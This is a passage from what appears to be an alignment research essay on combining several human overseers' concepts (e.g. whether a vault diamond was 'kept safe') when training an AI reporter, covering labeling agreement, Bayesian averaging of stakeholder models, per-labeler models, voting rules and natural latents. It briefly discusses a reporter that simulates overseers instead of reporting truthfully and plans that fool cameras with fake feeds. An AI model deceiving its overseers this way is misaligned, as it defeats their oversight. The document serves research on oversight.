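One example is a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in Washington. The task's guidelines treated geographic relations as permanent, so the correct label was that Lewinsky was located in Washington, even though an ordinary reader would understand that she had left.

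Guidelines can also include distinctions that readers can't apply. Aroyo and Welty asked people whether a sentence about a medical contrast agent described a *cause* of a disease or a *side effect*. The two terms had different definitions, but neither experts nor laypeople could tell which one applied. A rule for such sentences would produce agreement but hide the ambiguity in the text.

This objection is strongest when the goal is to learn how people understand something, and weaker when developers need one answer and have a good reason for their choice. An insurance company, for example, can reasonably decide that a returned diamond counts as safe. Even then, the labels no longer show whether B believes a "yes" or is only following the company's rule.

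*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) offers a partial remedy, in which labelers record the guideline they used for each example. If B cites the rule on returned diamonds and that rule later changes, the project can find all the labels that depend on it and change them. The project could also ask labelers to mark the cases they would have answered differently without the rule.

### How far readers of the same text disagree

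People and AI systems often disagree about what a document requires, even after reading it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models OpenAI's full specification and asked them to judge 5,000 responses. In one case, a parent had requested a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One model approved the response because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it for leaving out established science.

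Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements came from different readings of the specification, not from oversights. One judge objected to 48% of responses and the other two to about 36%, but none was the strictest in every context, so adjusting a threshold wouldn't make them agree. The requests were designed to make two values conflict, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

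Studies with human readers cover a range of tasks. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six legal experts attended a training session on the EU's AI Act, then judged whether technical documents complied with it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a second expert applied a codebook without seeing the first expert's labels. The hardest question, about what happened to an AI's claim after a user disagreed, had four possible answers. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), recruited annotators decided whether a response contained one specific fault. In *UDHRBench* (2026), two people rated how well AI answers fitted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

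| Study | Readers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Recruited annotators, one specific fault | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| *UDHRBench* | The two people who wrote the questions | 81.9%, weighted kappa 0.80 |
| *AIReg-Bench* | Legal experts trained together | Krippendorff's alpha 0.65 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | Two experts, hardest question | kappa 0.54 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three AI models, difficult requests | 68% to 77%, kappa 0.42 |

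The last column mixes several measures, so small differences mean little. Weighted kappa, for instance, penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements. Still, the study with the narrowest question had the highest percentage agreement, and legally trained experts didn't all read the law the same way.

Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. In *SpecEval* (2025), people judged 60 responses against individual statements from OpenAI's specification. Kappa was low, which the paper attributes to most responses complying. If two people each approve 95% of responses, they should agree on 90.5% by chance, so actual agreement of 90% would give a kappa slightly below zero. A project should report both raw agreement and kappa, and include enough examples of each answer.

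Rewriting rules can reduce disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five AI models judged whether responses followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the cases.

The researchers then used two ideas from law. They revised rules until simulated readers with different styles of interpretation agreed more often, and they told all the judges to use the same style, such as reading a rule narrowly. Both methods made judgements more consistent overall, although the effect of a shared style depended on the rule.

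Human readers may benefit less from such rewriting. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed definitions cut disagreement between AI models by a factor of up to 57. Human annotators struggled with the same level of detail and relied on intuition instead of the written rules. A long document might therefore help AI judges agree while human overseers keep using their own concepts.

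Agreement is also a dangerous goal on its own. A rule that counts the diamond as safe whenever the vault door is shut would be easy to apply but useless. He and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity reflects legitimate trade-offs, which a search for the least disputed wording could remove.

### Conformity and compromise

People may also agree because they want to fit in. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) distinguish changing one's mind from changing it for the better. They cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors gave an obviously wrong answer to see whether the one real participant would follow. In their own forecasting experiment, group size affected how likely people were to revise their forecasts, but not how much the forecasts improved.

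Forecasters eventually find out who was right, but no later event will show whether A or B has the right definition of "kept safe". A panel therefore can't use accuracy to tell whether people changed their answers because they were persuaded or because they conformed. Anonymity hides people's rank, but it doesn't hide how many of them hold a view. If B sees four lists with A's definition, B may give way without hearing a good reason.

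A project can check for conformity by keeping the panelists' private first drafts and asking those who changed their definitions what persuaded them. It can also have the panelists label some difficult cases alone a few weeks later, without the agreed text. If B goes back to "no" on returned diamonds, the discussion changed B's answers but not B's concept. That may be acceptable in a prescriptive project, as long as B follows the text while labeling.

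Sincere compromise has a different drawback. Suppose the panel decides that a diamond was kept safe if it never left the building and was in the vault at closing time.

| What happened | A | B | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard took it to an office and brought it back | yes | no | yes |
| Somebody took it across town and brought it back | yes | no | no |

The panel's definition is coherent, and a direct translator could learn it. But it differs from both A's and B's original concepts, and perhaps no one outside the panel shares it. Someone who thinks like A and reads that the diamond was "not kept safe" will conclude it is gone. People who use the reporter need the definition as much as the labelers do, and giving the variable a less familiar name might remind them to look it up.

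### Testing the definition on new people

The best check is to try the definition on people who had no part in writing it. *UDHRBench* doesn't do this, because its two annotators also wrote the questions and may share an understanding that isn't in the text. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* comes closer with its second expert, but one extra reader can't show how most people would understand a codebook.

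A project could recruit two new groups and give both the full facts of each case. One group would also get the panel's definition, while the other would see only the words "kept safe". Suppose the panelists agree with one another on 95% of difficult cases. If new readers with the definition match the panel on only 70%, the panelists are relying on something they didn't write down. If those readers match the panel on 93% but the group without the definition matches on 55%, the definition conveys the panel's concept, but that concept isn't the ordinary one.

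As in the test for a single answer key, most of the cases should lie near the boundary, where differences show up. When readers disagree, the project should ask each of them which sentence led to their answer, then rewrite those sentences. It should test the new version on different people, because the first group has already learned what the panel meant.

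## Keeping the overseers' models separate

A project can learn a separate human-concept mapping for each overseer, or for each group of overseers who think alike, and leave the answers uncombined until somebody has to act on them. Overseers can then keep their own concepts instead of agreeing on one definition before they label, and their disagreement stays visible. Fisheries scientists have tried something similar with Bayesian networks.

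### Six models of one herring stock

Herring in the central Baltic Sea were growing slowly and the stock was shrinking, but people who knew the fishery disagreed about why. The cause matters because the right response is more fishing under some explanations and less under others. *Judgement and Knowledge in Fisheries involving Stakeholders* (Pastoors, Ulrich and colleagues, 2012) describes how JAKFISH, a European research project, recruited six people to explain the changes. They were two Swedish researchers, an Estonian fisheries manager, a representative of Finnish fishers, a Polish fisherman, and an Estonian member of parliament who spoke for an environmental group.

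Between February and June 2009, each of them built a Bayesian network in a separate interview of four to six hours. The networks covered the factors affecting herring egg survival, growth, and natural mortality, meaning deaths from causes other than fishing. *The added value of participatory modelling in fisheries management* (Röckmann, Ulrich and colleagues, 2012) reports that some interviewees gave exact instructions for drawing the graph. Others preferred to talk, so the interviewer drew a graph from their words and then described it back to them to check it. Some were clearly tired by the time they had to say how unsure they were about the strength of each effect. The interviewees chose the variables and described the relationships, but the analyst supplied the rest of the mathematical structure, so each person's model also contains some of the analyst's views.

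In 2010 the team merged the six models by *Bayesian model averaging*, which treats each model as a rival hypothesis about how the stock works. A manual from ICES, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, gives the formula. If M₁ to Mₙ are the experts' models, the merged probability of a result x is

P(x) = P(M₁) × P(x | M₁) + P(M₂) × P(x | M₂) + … + P(Mₙ) × P(x | Mₙ)

This is a linear pool in which each weight P(Mᵢ) is the analyst's probability that expert i is right. Analysts often start with equal weights. When data y arrive, they multiply each weight by P(y | Mᵢ), the probability of those data under expert i's model, and rescale the results to add up to one.

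Suppose two experts disagree about how herring do in years with few sprat, a small fish that eats the same food. The first expert's model gives herring a 60% chance of growing well in such a year, and the second expert's gives them 20%. With equal weights, the merged forecast is 40%. The herring then grow well in a year with few sprat. Multiplying each model's weight by the chance it gave this outcome yields 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Rescaled to sum to 1, the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the forecast for the next such year rises to 50%. Each further year with few sprat triples the odds in favour of the first expert's model if the herring grow well, and halves them if they don't.

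The method assumes that one of the models is right. If herring actually grow well in half of these years, neither expert is right. After 20 such years, ten good and ten bad, the first expert would still have a weight of 98%, and the merged forecast would be 59%. With enough data, the average tends to approach the least wrong model instead of a good blend.

The herring study gave more weight to views that the stock data supported better (Mäntyniemi, Haapasaari and colleagues, 2013, *Incorporating stakeholders' knowledge to stock assessment*). The six people held quite different views about what drives the stock, but Röckmann and colleagues conclude that people can disagree about this and still agree on how to manage the fishery. A project with several overseers should likewise check whether their models all recommend the same action, because if they do, nobody needs to merge them.

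When the models do recommend different actions, the weights can matter a lot. ICES describes 11 experts who estimated how long an earthen dam would last once its core began to leak. Their combined answer was about a week with equal weights, and about 70 days with a method that gave more weight to experts who had done well on test questions with known answers.

Weights are also only as reliable as the data used to set them. Some of the six worried that the catch records used to check their models could be wrong by an unknown amount. Their worry was reasonable, since a review by Aps and Lassen, which Pastoors and colleagues summarize, found evidence of extensive underreporting of catches from Baltic stocks. If boats hide part of their catch, more fish disappear than the records explain, and a model that attributes the extra losses to natural deaths may get too much weight.

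The participants also doubted that the merged model would be useful, according to JAKFISH's *Final Report Summary*. In *Involving stakeholders in building integrated fisheries models using Bayesian methods*, Haapasaari, Mäntyniemi and Kuikka (2013) judged the averaging method too complex for wider use with stakeholders without further development.

### What the data can't decide

The herring team averaged only the participants' models of the biology. In a second task, participants drew diagrams of the management problem, including what the fishery should aim for, and the researchers compared these diagrams without weighting them. *Baltic Herring Fisheries Management* (Haapasaari, Mäntyniemi and Kuikka, 2012) reports on five of the diagrams. The scientists concentrated on biological concerns, while the fisher, the manager and the environmental representative also included markets and the fishing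 industry. Stock data can help settle what makes herring grow, but not whether a good herring policy has to protect fishers' incomes.

The meaning of "kept safe" is like the fishery's aims in this respect. Suppose overseers A and B have the same beliefs about thieves, locks and cameras. They give the same probability to everything observable in the vault, so P(y | A) equals P(y | B) for every observation y. Multiplying both weights by the same number and rescaling leaves them unchanged. If the analyst gave A's model a weight of 0.6 on the first day, it will still be 0.6 after a million days of perfect records.

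The result is worse if A and B also differ in their beliefs. Suppose A expects the diamond to leave the vault on 10% of days, B expects 20%, and it actually leaves on 20 days out of 100. B's model gave these data about 85 times the probability that A's did, so B's weight rises from 0.5 to almost 0.99. A project that averages the two complete models would then use B's definition of "kept safe" nearly all the time, because B better predicted how often the diamond leaves the vault. To avoid this, the project should weight beliefs by how well they predict and leave the definitions out of the calculation.

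Treating the overseers' labels as the data doesn't help either. A's definition predicts A's labels better than B's definition does, so if A supplied most of the labels, the weights can reflect only that.

### A separate answer for each labeler

If developers attach the labeler's identity to each example, a reporter achieves the lowest loss by matching each person's answers separately. It can then distinguish the two plans that scored alike under the mixed reporter, which was trained with 60% of its labels from A and 40% from B.

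| Plan | Mixed reporter | Answer for A | Answer for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody is certain to borrow the diamond and return it | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| The diamond has a 60% chance of never leaving and a 40% chance of disappearing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Overseers who give different answers about fully known facts probably disagree about meaning, but if they all give the same intermediate answer, the uncertainty is about the diamond.

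Machine-learning researchers have mostly built such models for tasks like detecting hate speech. In one early design, a shared network, the *encoder*, turns each example into a list of numbers, and a small final layer for each labeler, called a *head*, turns that list into that person's label. Every label helps train the encoder, but each head learns only from its own labeler's labels. In the vault, the encoder could compute where the diamond was at each moment. A's head would use the last entry in that record, and B's head would use the smallest entry.

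Separate heads work poorly when thousands of people each label only a few examples. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, describes models that instead learn an *embedding*, a short list of numbers, for each labeler and take it as input along with the example. People who label alike can end up with similar embeddings, so the model can use one person's labels to improve its guesses about another. Embeddings are also smaller than heads. If the encoder produces 768 numbers, a yes-or-no head needs 769 parameters per person, while an embedding might need 16. The survey also mentions a 2025 method by Ignatev and colleagues in which a second network generates a small set of adjustments to the main model for each labeler, so there is no need to store an embedding for everyone.

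The simplest design adds the labeler's ID to the model's input text. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), which studies how people recognise the values behind an argument, notes that this saves computation because one model serves all the labelers. But it also warns that an ID alone may not capture the differences between them.

*A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) models groups instead of individuals. It combines the encoded text with one embedding for the labeler's demographic group and another for the group that the text is about. Two heads each produce a score, and the model adds the scores. Each label updates only the encoder, the heads and the two embeddings involved, which according to the paper makes the model less prone to problems with sparse data. An oversight project could use a second embedding for the kind of object being guarded,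 since an insurer who is unconcerned about a borrowed diamond may feel differently about a borrowed painting.

Language models can also imitate particular labelers, but they need to see some of each person's work. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tests models on reproducing both a person's label and their explanation for it. In the simplest condition, the model gets only an ID for the person. The paper uses this condition to measure the model's default behaviour, because the model has seen nothing tied to that ID. Other conditions add examples of the person's answers, a written profile of their habits, or further training.

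The same paper tests whether a classifier can recognise which labeler produced an answer. Accuracy rose sharply when the classifier could judge a batch of one person's answers together, especially when the researchers had removed much of the content. So labelers have stable habits, but a single answer reveals little about them. Some of those habits may be in how people write explanations, and an overseer's favourite phrases don't show where that overseer draws the boundary of "kept safe".

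A model with labeler identities should therefore have to predict labels better than one without them. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) includes a baseline that is given only the text, alongside models with IDs, embeddings and separate heads. If adding identities doesn't improve predictions of each overseer's labels on new boundary cases, either the overseers mean the same thing or the model hasn't learned how they differ.

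Separate answers avoid averaging across overseers, but the reporter may still simulate each one. In the earlier example, B suspected tampering whenever the picture flickered. A reporter answering specifically for B can learn this habit more precisely than one trained on a mixture, and a simulator of B would then fit B's labels better than a direct translator into B's concept. Developers still need another reason to expect translation, and they now need one for each overseer.

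### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) combines such predictions with an explicit choice of who should decide. A model learns to predict the judgments of each labeler in a dataset. A developer then specifies the characteristics of the person in each seat of an imaginary jury. For each new example, the system repeatedly draws a jury of labelers who match those characteristics, predicts how each would judge the example, and averages the predictions. The verdict is the median of these averages.

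For a jury with six seats, the model might predict that an insurer would rate a returned diamond 0.95 safe and that a registrar would rate it 0.05 safe. With four insurers and two registrars, the average is (4 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05) ÷ 6, or 0.65. With two insurers and four registrars, it is 0.35. Repeated draws make the result depend less on which insurers happen to be picked, but they don't change how many seats the insurers have.

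In a mixed reporter, the work schedule determines this choice without anybody noticing. With a jury, somebody has to write the choice down, and Gordon and colleagues' system also displays the jurors' predictions so the developer can see who dissented. If a project hasn't recorded the relevant characteristics, it could form groups from the labels themselves, as researchers did with the neuron experts.

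### Acting on three answers

A project eventually has to decide whether to run a plan. To compare rules for making that decision, suppose there is a third overseer, C, who restores jewellery. C counts the diamond as kept safe if it is in the vault at closing time and has no new scratches. Suppose also that the predictor evaluates 1,000 plans, predicts the outcome of each correctly and with certainty, and has a perfect mapping for each overseer.

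| Outcome | Plans | A objects | B objects | C objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault, unscratched | 900 | no | no | no |
| Somebody steals it | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Somebody borrows it and returns it unscratched | 50 | no | yes | no |
| Somebody borrows it and returns it scratched | 20 | no | yes | yes |
| It stays in the vault but gets scratched | 10 | no | no | yes |

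The project could follow one named overseer, take a majority vote, stop whenever any overseer objects, or take a weighted average. For example, A's objection could count for 0.5, B's for 0.3 and C's for 0.2, and the project could stop any plan whose objections total at least 0.25. That threshold makes sense if letting a harmful plan through is four times as bad as stopping a plan.

Whether stopping a plan is a false alarm depends on whose concept is the standard, so each rule needs three counts.

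| Rule | Plans stopped | False alarms for A, B, C | Harmful plans let through for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 70, 30 |
| Follow B | 90 | 70, 0, 50 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Follow C | 50 | 30, 10, 0 | 0, 50, 0 |
| Majority | 40 | 20, 0, 0 | 0, 50, 10 |
| Weighted average | 90 | 70, 0, 50 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Stop if anybody objects | 100 | 80, 10, 50 | 0, 0, 0 |

Following A never causes a false alarm here, because A objects only to theft, which everyone considers harmful. But it lets through 70 plans that B considers harmful. Majority voting never stops a plan to borrow the diamond and return it unscratched, however strongly B objects. Stopping a plan whenever anyone objects lets through nothing that anyone considers harmful, but causes 80 false alarms for A. The weighted average stops exactly the plans that B would, although B has less than a third of the weight. At this threshold,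 B's objection is enough to stop a plan and C's alone isn't.

Real mappings also make mistakes. Suppose each wrongly rejects 2% of the 900 plans that all three overseers consider safe, and that the mistakes are independent. A named overseer's mapping then stops 18 of these plans. Majority voting stops about one, the weighted average about 36, and the rule that anybody can stop a plan about 53. Under that last rule, the number rises as the team grows, to about 165 with ten overseers and about 780 with a hundred.

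The chance of missing a theft moves the other way. If each mapping independently misses 5% of thefts, a named overseer's mapping misses one in 20, the majority misses about one in 140, and all three miss only one in 8,000. But these mappings probably share an encoder and a predictor, and may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where they always do, every rule misses one theft in 20 and stops the same 18 safe plans.

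The consequences of stopping should influence the choice. If "stop" means sending a plan to a person for review, then reviewing 100 plans in 1,000 may be acceptable in order to hear every objection. If it means leaving a fire unattended because B doesn't want the diamond moved, someone with authority should be able to overrule B. A named overseer makes most sense when one person already has that authority or will bear the loss, as an insurer might.

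Whatever rule the project uses, it should apply it only to the final choice between running and stopping the plan, since voting separately on linked questions can produce contradictory answers. It should also ask its overseers about that choice directly. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code banning outfits of that description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it matched the description. A mapping trained on an overseer's answers to "Did the diamond leave the vault?" may therefore lead the project to stop plans more often than that overseer would if asked "Should we stop this plan?"

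### Too few labels from each person

Splitting the data between overseers leaves less for each mapping. If returned diamonds make up 1% of the examples and an overseer labels 200 randomly chosen examples, they will see two returned diamonds on average, with a 13% chance of seeing none. In that case, the model would have to guess that overseer's answer from other people's.

Choosing the examples helps far more than adding random ones. Suppose the project knows that some overseers think like A and others like B, and that people make mistakes on 6.4% of labels, the rate estimated from the animal and politician experiment. One label on a returned diamond then favours the right concept by about 15 to 1, and two matching labels favour it by more than 200 to 1. Staging a few such cases for every overseer takes minutes. This works only for differences the project has thought of, so the staged cases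 should come from disputes that overseers have had.

A separate mapping will learn a careless overseer's mistakes as readily as a careful overseer's concept. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking people on examples where nobody could reasonably disagree. In the vault, those would be diamonds that never moved and diamonds that disappeared for good. An overseer who gets these right but labels returned diamonds differently from everyone else probably warrants a separate mapping.

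Developers also need to test each overseer's mapping against new labels from that overseer. Fleisig and colleagues note that most studies that model individual labelers still score the results against majority or average labels. If most overseers are insurers, a perfect mapping for the registrar would score worse on that test than one that ignored the registrar. Even when they use the registrar's own labels, developers should not expect the mapping to match them more often than the registrar would when labeling the same examples again.

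### Groups that hide their own disagreements

Grouping overseers gives each mapping more data, but it can still mix different ways of thinking within a group. If some members think like A and others like B, the project may report their average as "the group's view", although no member holds it.

Demographic groups are especially likely to be mixed in this way. Fleisig and colleagues report that differences between such groups explain only part of labelers' disagreement. They cite Orlikowski and colleagues, who found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, taken one at a time, did little to predict disagreement about hate speech. In separate work, Fleisig's team found that race mattered for this task but gender and education did not. Knowing how people used social media and whether they thought toxic content was a problem also helped a great deal.

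Some causes of differences between overseers would never appear on a demographic form. Miceli and Posada described Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked wrong because the Spanish translations of some English words cover slightly different sets of objects. Those workers differed from their employers about what a word covers, as A and B do about "kept safe", and the project counted the difference as error.

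Finer groups can help. *Beyond Consensus* describes a 2026 model by Xu and colleagues with specialised components for capturing how demographic traits combine. But a model given only people's traits cannot distinguish two people who share all of them. A project that must use groups should keep everyone's individual labels, so that it can check how often members of a group disagree on boundary cases and split the group if needed.

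### Whose model counts

Even with separate mappings, somebody has to decide who gets one. In the herring study, the team chose six people from different countries and parts of the industry. With equal starting weights, the two Swedish researchers would together have a third of the total and the Polish fisherman a sixth. Data could later correct those weights on questions of biology. But if the team had also averaged the participants' aims for the fishery, the choice of participants would have determined the result.

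Labeling projects often make this choice by accident. Fleisig and colleagues point out that crowdwork platforms aren't representative of most populations, and that many projects don't limit how much one person can label, so a dataset may mainly contain the opinions of the people who label the most. Weighting everyone equally isn't obviously fair either, because people differ in how much they know about a case and how much they stand to lose if the system gets it wrong. Recruiting more people from a small affected group could represent its views better, but the extra work falls on its members. Keeping detailed records of individuals' opinions also puts their privacy at risk.

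Including more people may not increase agreement. JAKFISH compared six systems of fisheries management in Europe, Australia and the United States and found that those with more participation tended to have more disagreement about facts and values. Six cases can't establish whether participation causes disagreement or disagreement causes participation. Wider participation may reveal existing disagreements, or a contested fishery may attract more participants.

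A project can at least choose its seats and weights before it knows which plans they will stop, publish those choices, and then test how much they matter. With the same 1,000 plans and threshold of 0.25, equal weights for A, B and C stop 100 plans, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 stop 90, and weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 stop 40.

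## Asking only questions on which the overseers' models agree

A project needs seats and weights only for questions its overseers answer differently. It can avoid many such questions by training the reporter only on questions that have the same answer in every overseer's model. Then no overseer has to adopt a colleague's definition, and developers can train a single mapping on everyone's labels.

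### Splitting a question until the answers match

A project can look for such questions in five steps:

1. Write the question exactly as the reporter will receive it.
2. Collect a range of cases, including some that might divide the overseers, and describe each one so completely that nobody has to infer anything.
3. Have each overseer answer alone, and let them say if they don't understand the question.
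4. Keep the question if all the answers match, ignoring anyone who didn't understand it.
5. Otherwise, ask the overseers which fact decided their answer, turn each of those facts into a plainer question, and start again.

The question "Was it kept safe?" fails at the fourth step. When asked which fact decides the answer, A mentions where the diamond is at closing time, B mentions whether it ever left, and C, the jewellery restorer, also mentions scratches. Each of these facts then becomes a question.

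| What happened | Kept safe, for A, B, C | Is it in the vault now? | Did it leave today? | Does it have new scratches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never moved | yes, yes, yes | yes | no | no |
| Somebody stole it, unscratched | no, no, no | no | yes | no |
| Somebody borrowed it and returned it unscratched | yes, no, yes | yes | yes | no |
| It stayed in the vault but got scratched | yes, yes, no | yes | no | yes |

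All three overseers give the same answers in the last three columns, and those answers are enough to work out each overseer's verdict. C, for example, calls the diamond safe if the answer to the first question is "yes" and the answer to the third is "no". Anyone can read rules like this, so the disagreement is no longer hidden inside a trained mapping. But somebody still has to choose between the verdicts before running a plan.

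Complete descriptions keep the procedure from rejecting questions just because the overseers expect different things. But it will probably still reject a question about the future, such as "Is somebody likely to try again tomorrow?", because each guard answers from their own probabilities. The project could instead ask whether anybody has copied the key. It could also ask which of two events is more likely, since the swine fever experts agreed more on order than on numbers.

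If the project required two overseers' answers to match on every case the first time, careless slips would make it reject most good questions. At the slip rate estimated earlier, two overseers who mean the same thing still give different answers on 12% of cases, so only 8% of good questions would pass a test of 20 cases. If the project repeats the mismatched cases and counts a disagreement only when it occurs three times in a row, 97% would pass.

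The opposite error is to keep a question because the test cases were too easy to reveal the overseers' disagreement. If two overseers disagree about 1% of the cases the reporter will be asked about, a random sample of 100 will include none of those cases about 37% of the time, so the awkward cases matter here too.

Splitting questions can also go on forever. For example, "Did the diamond leave?" has no clear answer when a guard stops in the doorway holding it. The project would do better to omit such cases from the training data than to define the boundary to the millimetre, unless a thief could exploit the gap.

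### The case for narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues limit their problem in a similar way, to what they call *narrow* elicitation. They want answers only to questions that already mean something to the human, and only where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts or mention events that no human could ask about.

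For example, tiny machines in a man's brain might make him say "7" when somebody asks for a random number. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's answer, because people expect no explanation beyond chance. But if the machines make him say "Paris" when somebody asks for the capital of France, it would be plainly wrong to report that he learned it in school, because people do have that explanation for the answer and here it is false.

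They think there is a good chance that narrow questions are enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. They also argue that nobody needs to judge borderline cases if things are going well, because something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy.

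The overseers most want to know why the people on camera look safe. The ordinary explanation is that the AI looked after them and a working camera recorded the result. But the same picture could come from a fake video feed, lifelike automata, or actors trained to look happy. The reporter doesn't have to explain how these alternatives work, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation when it is false.

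### Narrow questions with several overseers

A question can be unambiguous to each overseer and still get different answers from them. A and B are each certain whether the returned diamond was "kept safe", but they disagree. A project that only asks its overseers whether a question is clear would keep this one, so it has to compare their answers too.

The idea that ambiguity is a warning sign is also harder to apply. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, the overseers disagree about 80 plans that don't involve theft. Treating every disagreement as a warning would stop all 80, although each is acceptable to at least one overseer. People have disagreed since long before AI about whether somebody with a well-managed illness is "healthy", and such disagreement doesn't suggest that anything has gone wrong.

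Overseers are more likely to agree on the questions about causes. An insurer and a museum registrar may differ about what makes a life happy, but they should agree about whether the person on the screen is an actor. Whether a question is narrow still depends on who asks it. A neuroscientist might have a detailed explanation of how the brain picks a random number, and "randomness" would then be a false answer to a question that most people couldn't ask. The procedure lets overseers say that they don't understand because the project would otherwise lose every question that needs expertise.

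Narrow answers also have to guide choices, and this is the part of the argument that least accounts for a group of overseers. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person comparing possible versions of themselves from tomorrow. One has eaten and another has missed a meal, so the person would rather leave later decisions to the one who has eaten. Each chosen version then picks a successor in the same way, until one understands enough to judge the distant future.

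The procedure starts from one person's preferences. If one plan feeds only A and another feeds only B, A and B can agree about who ate under each plan and still choose different successors. Their agreement about the facts gives them a common basis for bargaining, but it doesn't settle how to divide the food. Christiano and colleagues do consider averaging the judgements of several possible successors, because the future is uncertain. They say this raises questions about aggregation that aren't straightforward, though they believe people can resolve them.

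### When one person's variable must exist in another's model

The filtering procedure finds matching answers by trial and error. The theory of *natural latents* is meant to identify in advance which variables translate between models. A *latent* is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the theory "a first answer" to the question of whether two models whose predictions match must have variables that translate between them. It also mentions *condensation*, Eisenstat's approach to studying how an agent's concepts arise from its predictions.

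Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. Let Λ be the first agent's hidden variable and M the second agent's. Their main theorem takes the two conditions that the temperature of a gas met earlier and asks each agent's variable to meet only one of them:

- *Mediation*: the parts are independent given M, so P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M).
- *Redundancy*: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

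If both conditions hold, Λ is a function of M. Otherwise, Λ could still be "hot" or "cold" once M is known. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ would each determine which it is, so we could learn something about X₂ from X₁ even though we already knew M. Mediation rules this out.

A natural latent is a single variable that meets both conditions. The first agent needs redundancy because the second agent might use almost anything as its hidden variable M. M could be X₁ itself, since nothing in X₁ remains unknown once X₁ is known. The first agent's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

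Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the remaining uncertainty in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, somebody flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 flips. The first agent only cares whether the first batch has mostly heads, while the second thinks about the coin's exact bias and initially considers every bias equally likely.

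The two batches nearly always have the same majority, except when the bias is very close to 50%. On average, seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem allows for twice that error, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Translating the majority into the bias is much less accurate, because "mostly heads" is compatible with any bias above 50%.

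The same calculation works for the question "Is the diamond in the vault now?" Suppose a camera and a scale under the pedestal each give the wrong answer 1% of the time, and the diamond is equally likely to be there or not. Either reading alone leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Any variable that fully explains why the two readings tend to agree must then leave at most 0.16 bits, about as much as a 2.4% error rate leaves.

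This suggests a rough test: a question is plain if two separate pieces of evidence could each settle it. The result depends on how we divide the evidence. "Kept safe" failed earlier, when we divided the evidence into morning and evening, but it passes if we divide it into a full day's camera recording and a full day's scale readings, because each could settle both A's version and B's. Both versions would then translate into a sufficiently complete model of the day. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it doesn't determine which variable a person means by "kept safe". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that to communicate, people still have to find out which words refer to which variables.

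### When the overseers predict different things

The theorem also assumes that both agents give the same probability to every combination of the observations X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things. Experts who put the chance of tear marks in early swine fever at 0.15 and 0.95 are far from meeting this assumption.

We can also measure the gap between two sets of predictions in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of one set over the other. If either of these two experts is right, each infected pig provides an average of 2 to 3 bits of evidence against the other. After about 20 pigs, their predictions are roughly 50 bits apart.

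A gap of that size can destroy the guarantee. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel for million-bit messages. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and another is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in 2⁵⁰, so their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. The first agent's natural latent is the whole message. The second agent's is empty, because that agent sees almost no relationship between input and output to explain. The two latents therefore differ by a million bits.

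Two guards could be in the same position if one believed that the screen shows the vault and the other believed that it plays an old recording. The approximate theorem doesn't help them, because it allows for small failures of mediation and redundancy but not for small differences in predictions. The post describes another way to construct the variables that works much better for the message. With it, the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. A later addition proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound weakens as the number of observed variables grows.

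One commenter objects that agents who disagree this much live in very different worlds, so their concepts should differ. That seems right for the two guards. It is less clear for the pig experts, who may share the concept of a tear mark and differ only in how common tear marks are in their experience. The counterexample shows that agents who make different predictions can have very different variables, but not that they usually do.

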